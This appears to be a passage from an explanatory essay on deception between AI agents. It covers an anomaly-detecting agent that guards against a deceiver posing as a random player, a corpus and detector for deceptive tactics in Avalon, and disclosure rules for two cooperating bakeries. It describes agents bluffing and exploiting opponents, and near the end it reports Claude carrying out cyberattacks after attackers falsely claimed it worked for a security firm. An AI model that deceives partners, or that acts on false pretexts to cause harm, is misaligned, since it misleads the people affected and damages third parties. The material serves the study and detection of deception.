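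The method also needs a causal model. Except for effects one step ahead, experiments alone cannot show how much of an action's payoff comes through a particular causal path, so the designer needs a simulator or strong assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate what the delicate part would have been: simulate a trustworthy policy, use a rule for how that part usually changes, or freeze it at its present value. This is easy in the war game because the diagram has only a few points. If the other bakery's agent is a language model, the designer has to estimate what it would have believed after hearing something else, which nobody can read directly from the model.

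### Responding to behaviour that fits no model

An agent may also have to deal with partners that somebody else designed. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, ask how it can protect itself from a deceiver that it is unable to understand. A deceiver with order-2 theory of mind can predict everything that an order-1 agent will do, while the deceiver's own reasoning lies outside anything that the order-1 agent can model. (Alon and colleagues number each order one lower.)

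Their main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round. The receiver has order 1 and considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers after refusals, but each insists on keeping a minimum amount. The receiver should refuse low offers from these two until they improve, but refusing the random sender is pointless because refusals don't affect its offers.

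An order-2 sender exploits this by opening with a fairly generous offer, which the two bargaining types would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver accepts them. The low offers don't change the receiver's mind, because a random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other. The sender kept 40–70% more than the receiver expected it to.

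Alon and colleagues' remedy, the ℵ-IPOMDP ("aleph-IPOMDP"), adds an alarm to the interactive POMDP. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. For every type of opponent it can model, it simulates many ways in which the game could have gone so far.
2. It checks whether the opponent's moves look typical of that type. If the moves should be independent of one another, it can compare how often each one occurs. Otherwise it compresses the sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated sequences. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to look random.
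3. It checks whether its own total reward is within the range that it would expect from that type.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If at least one type is left, it carries on as before. If none is left, it switches to a defensive policy.

In the ultimatum game, the defensive policy is to refuse every further offer. This hurts the receiver too, but a deceiver that can predict what will trigger this policy has a reason to avoid it. In the simulations, deceivers still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and leave the receiver with total earnings that were plausible for a random sender. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

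The second test is zero-sum. One of two games is chosen at random, and only the row player learns which. The table shows the row player's payoffs, which equal the column player's losses. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can learn which game was chosen only from the row player's moves.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
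| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player chooses top in Game 1 and bottom in Game 2. An order-1 column player infers the game from this choice and loses nothing. An order-2 row player in Game 1 therefore opens with bottom, so that the column player chooses left and loses 4. But an order-3 column player recognises the bluff, answers bottom with right and wins 2.

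Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to the order-2 row player. When the column player's choices fitted none of the row player's models, the row player switched to minimax, choosing the action with the best worst case. In Game 1 this is top, the truthful choice. The column player then did best by choosing middle, and both scored zero. The alarm thus restored honest play, but it protected the player that had tried to bluff.

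Its main drawback is false alarms. If the limit on rewards is set at 0.3, as in the illustrated runs, the agent accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of its simulations. A genuinely random sender would then fail each check about 60% of the time, and a single failure is permanent. Alon and colleagues found that strict settings made the receiver reject genuinely random senders and lose the income from their offers. No setting was best against every type of sender.

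The ratio can also improve when the alarm leaves the receiver worse off. Against one of the deceivers, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no alarm. The outcome was more equal because both sides earned less. For the bakeries, an alarm this sensitive could end a profitable arrangement because a broken oven had made one bakery's orders erratic. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, and note that a warning might be enough where the players can talk.

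### Training agents to recognise deceptive tactics

The ℵ-IPOMDP agent detects that something is wrong but can't identify what. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, instead trained a model to recognise how deceivers talk. Their corpus contains 5,000 remarks from 250 simplified games of Avalon, each with three good players and two evil ones. One good player, the Investigator, has to name the evil pair.

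The other players' remarks follow 37 tactics, which the researchers group by how a remark treats the facts and what the speaker wants to achieve. The table gives one tactic from each group.

| Treatment of the facts | Cooperative | Defensive | Opportunistic | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Evidence sharing | Self-justification | Overstated contribution | Truthful misdirection |
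| Selective | Pragmatic silence | Half-truths | Cherry-picking | Strategic omission |
| Careless | Over-explaining | Vague filler | Technobabble | Confusion tactics |
| Contrary to fact | Honest mistake | Deflection | Strategic fabrication | Gaslighting |

In all but 25 games, which people had annotated, a program assigned the roles, teams and mission results, and language models chose most of the tactics and wrote the dialogue. For every round, GPT-5.4 also wrote the Investigator's reasoning without knowing the roles. For each player, it argued both that the player was good and that the player was evil, rated its suspicion and described what the player believed. For strongly suspected players, it added what they wanted the Investigator to believe. By the end of the game, it named the correct pair 93.2% of the time.

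Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the games, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it on the other 25 and on 20 games between people. Their best version also learned to name each player's tactic.

| Detector | Evil pair identified, held-out games | Evil pair identified, human games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
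| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 of 25 | 7 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 | – |

Matching Claude Opus 5.5 is impressive for such a small model, but 25 games are too few to establish a lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. In the human games, which are the harder test, the untrained model identified eight pairs with a different prompt, one more than the best trained version.

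Saad and colleagues emphasise that every trained detector beat the untrained model on human games when they scored all rounds instead of only the last. Their measure is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where P is the share of accused players who are evil and R is the share of evil players whom the detector accuses. The trained versions scored between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.43 and 0.46 for the untrained model. But two of the five suspects are evil, so a detector that accused all five in every round would have P = 0.4 and R = 1, and would score 0.57. The best version on the held-out games had a P of 0.53 on the human games, up from 0.49 before training. Nearly half of its accusations were still against innocent players. Training mainly made it accuse more people.

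The design of the corpus may explain why the skill transferred poorly. Only evil players can use the opportunistic and adversarial tactics, and only good players can use the cooperative ones, so 86% of the labelled remarks use a tactic reserved for one side. A detector that recognises the tactic can therefore usually identify the side. People don't follow this rule when they play, since a good player such as Merlin has to hide what he knows.

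The reward also affected how many players the detectors accused. With the first set of rewards, versions that did not learn to name tactics accused an average of 2.97 players per round, although only two were evil. Saad and colleagues then added a reward for rating evil players as more suspicious than good ones, and another for judging each player's side correctly. The average fell to 1.95, and the share of held-out games in which these versions identified both evil players rose from 33% to 64%.

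This kind of detector could help the bakeries decide when to check a claim, perhaps by asking for delivery records, but it would be a poor reason to punish a partner. A wrong accusation could end their agreement, whereas in Avalon it loses a vote. The bakeries also wouldn't learn each other's true roles afterward, as players do when a game of Avalon ends.

### Who may be kept in the dark

So far, the aim has been to keep the two agents honest with each other, but a designer who requires them to be completely open with everyone gives outsiders an advantage. If the mill asks for the highest price a bakery would pay and the bakery's agent answers truthfully, the bakery will probably end up paying that price. The negotiators that always kept their contracts were easily exploited by deviators, and the order-1 receiver lost money because its opponent could predict its reactions. Likewise, a poker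 player who never bluffs loses chips to an opponent who knows this.

An agent can often keep information private by declining to answer instead of lying, but this works only if it declines consistently. If a buyer's agent revealed the most it would pay whenever that amount was low and kept quiet otherwise, the seller would learn from its silence that the amount was high. The agent's bids can reveal the same information, which is a reason to let it vary them at random.

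Silence towards a partner needs different rules. Saad and colleagues class "pragmatic silence", which means leaving something out instead of lying, as cooperative, but "strategic omission" as adversarial because it leads the listener to a false conclusion. The words left unsaid could be identical in both cases. A designer can avoid having to judge the agent's purpose by deciding in advance what each party is entitled to know. For the bakeries, a reasonable set of rules might be:

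| Information | To the other bakery's agent | To the mill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flour needed this week | Must disclose | May withhold |
| Any change to an agreed order | Must disclose before ordering | May withhold until ordering |
| Highest acceptable price | May withhold | May withhold |

In a cooperative system, a duty to disclose guards against deception better than a ban on lying, because an agent that may not say anything false can still mislead its partner with half-truths about its needs. After training, the model built by He and colleagues told fewer outright lies but more partial ones.

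Whether an agent should ever make false statements depends partly on what its silence would reveal. In Werewolf, ordinary villagers say that they are villagers, so a werewolf who refuses to answer gives itself away, and an agent that could not lie would be almost useless in that role. Buyers who decline to name the highest price they would pay reveal little, since most buyers decline. A ban on false statements would therefore hamper the bakeries much less than a werewolf. The ban is also practical because an auditor can check a statement against the agent's records more easily than establish why the agent stayed silent.

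Allowing lies to the mill might win a better price. Strudler defends some lies about reservation prices where the setting is fair, and a professional supplier may well expect them. But the other bakery's agent may see those lies and then have reason to doubt what it is told. The designer would also have to train or instruct an agent to lie to some listeners but not others, and rely on it to tell them apart.

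That is difficult even for rules that only permit silence. Saad and colleagues cite a case in which Claude carried out cyberattacks after the attackers told it that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing. An agent that accepts a false story about its own employer might also accept one about who is asking it questions. If the mill successfully posed as the other bakery, the agent would tell the mill exactly how much flour its own bakery needed. Rules that depend on who is listening therefore require a way to verify the listener's identity without relying on the listener's claims.
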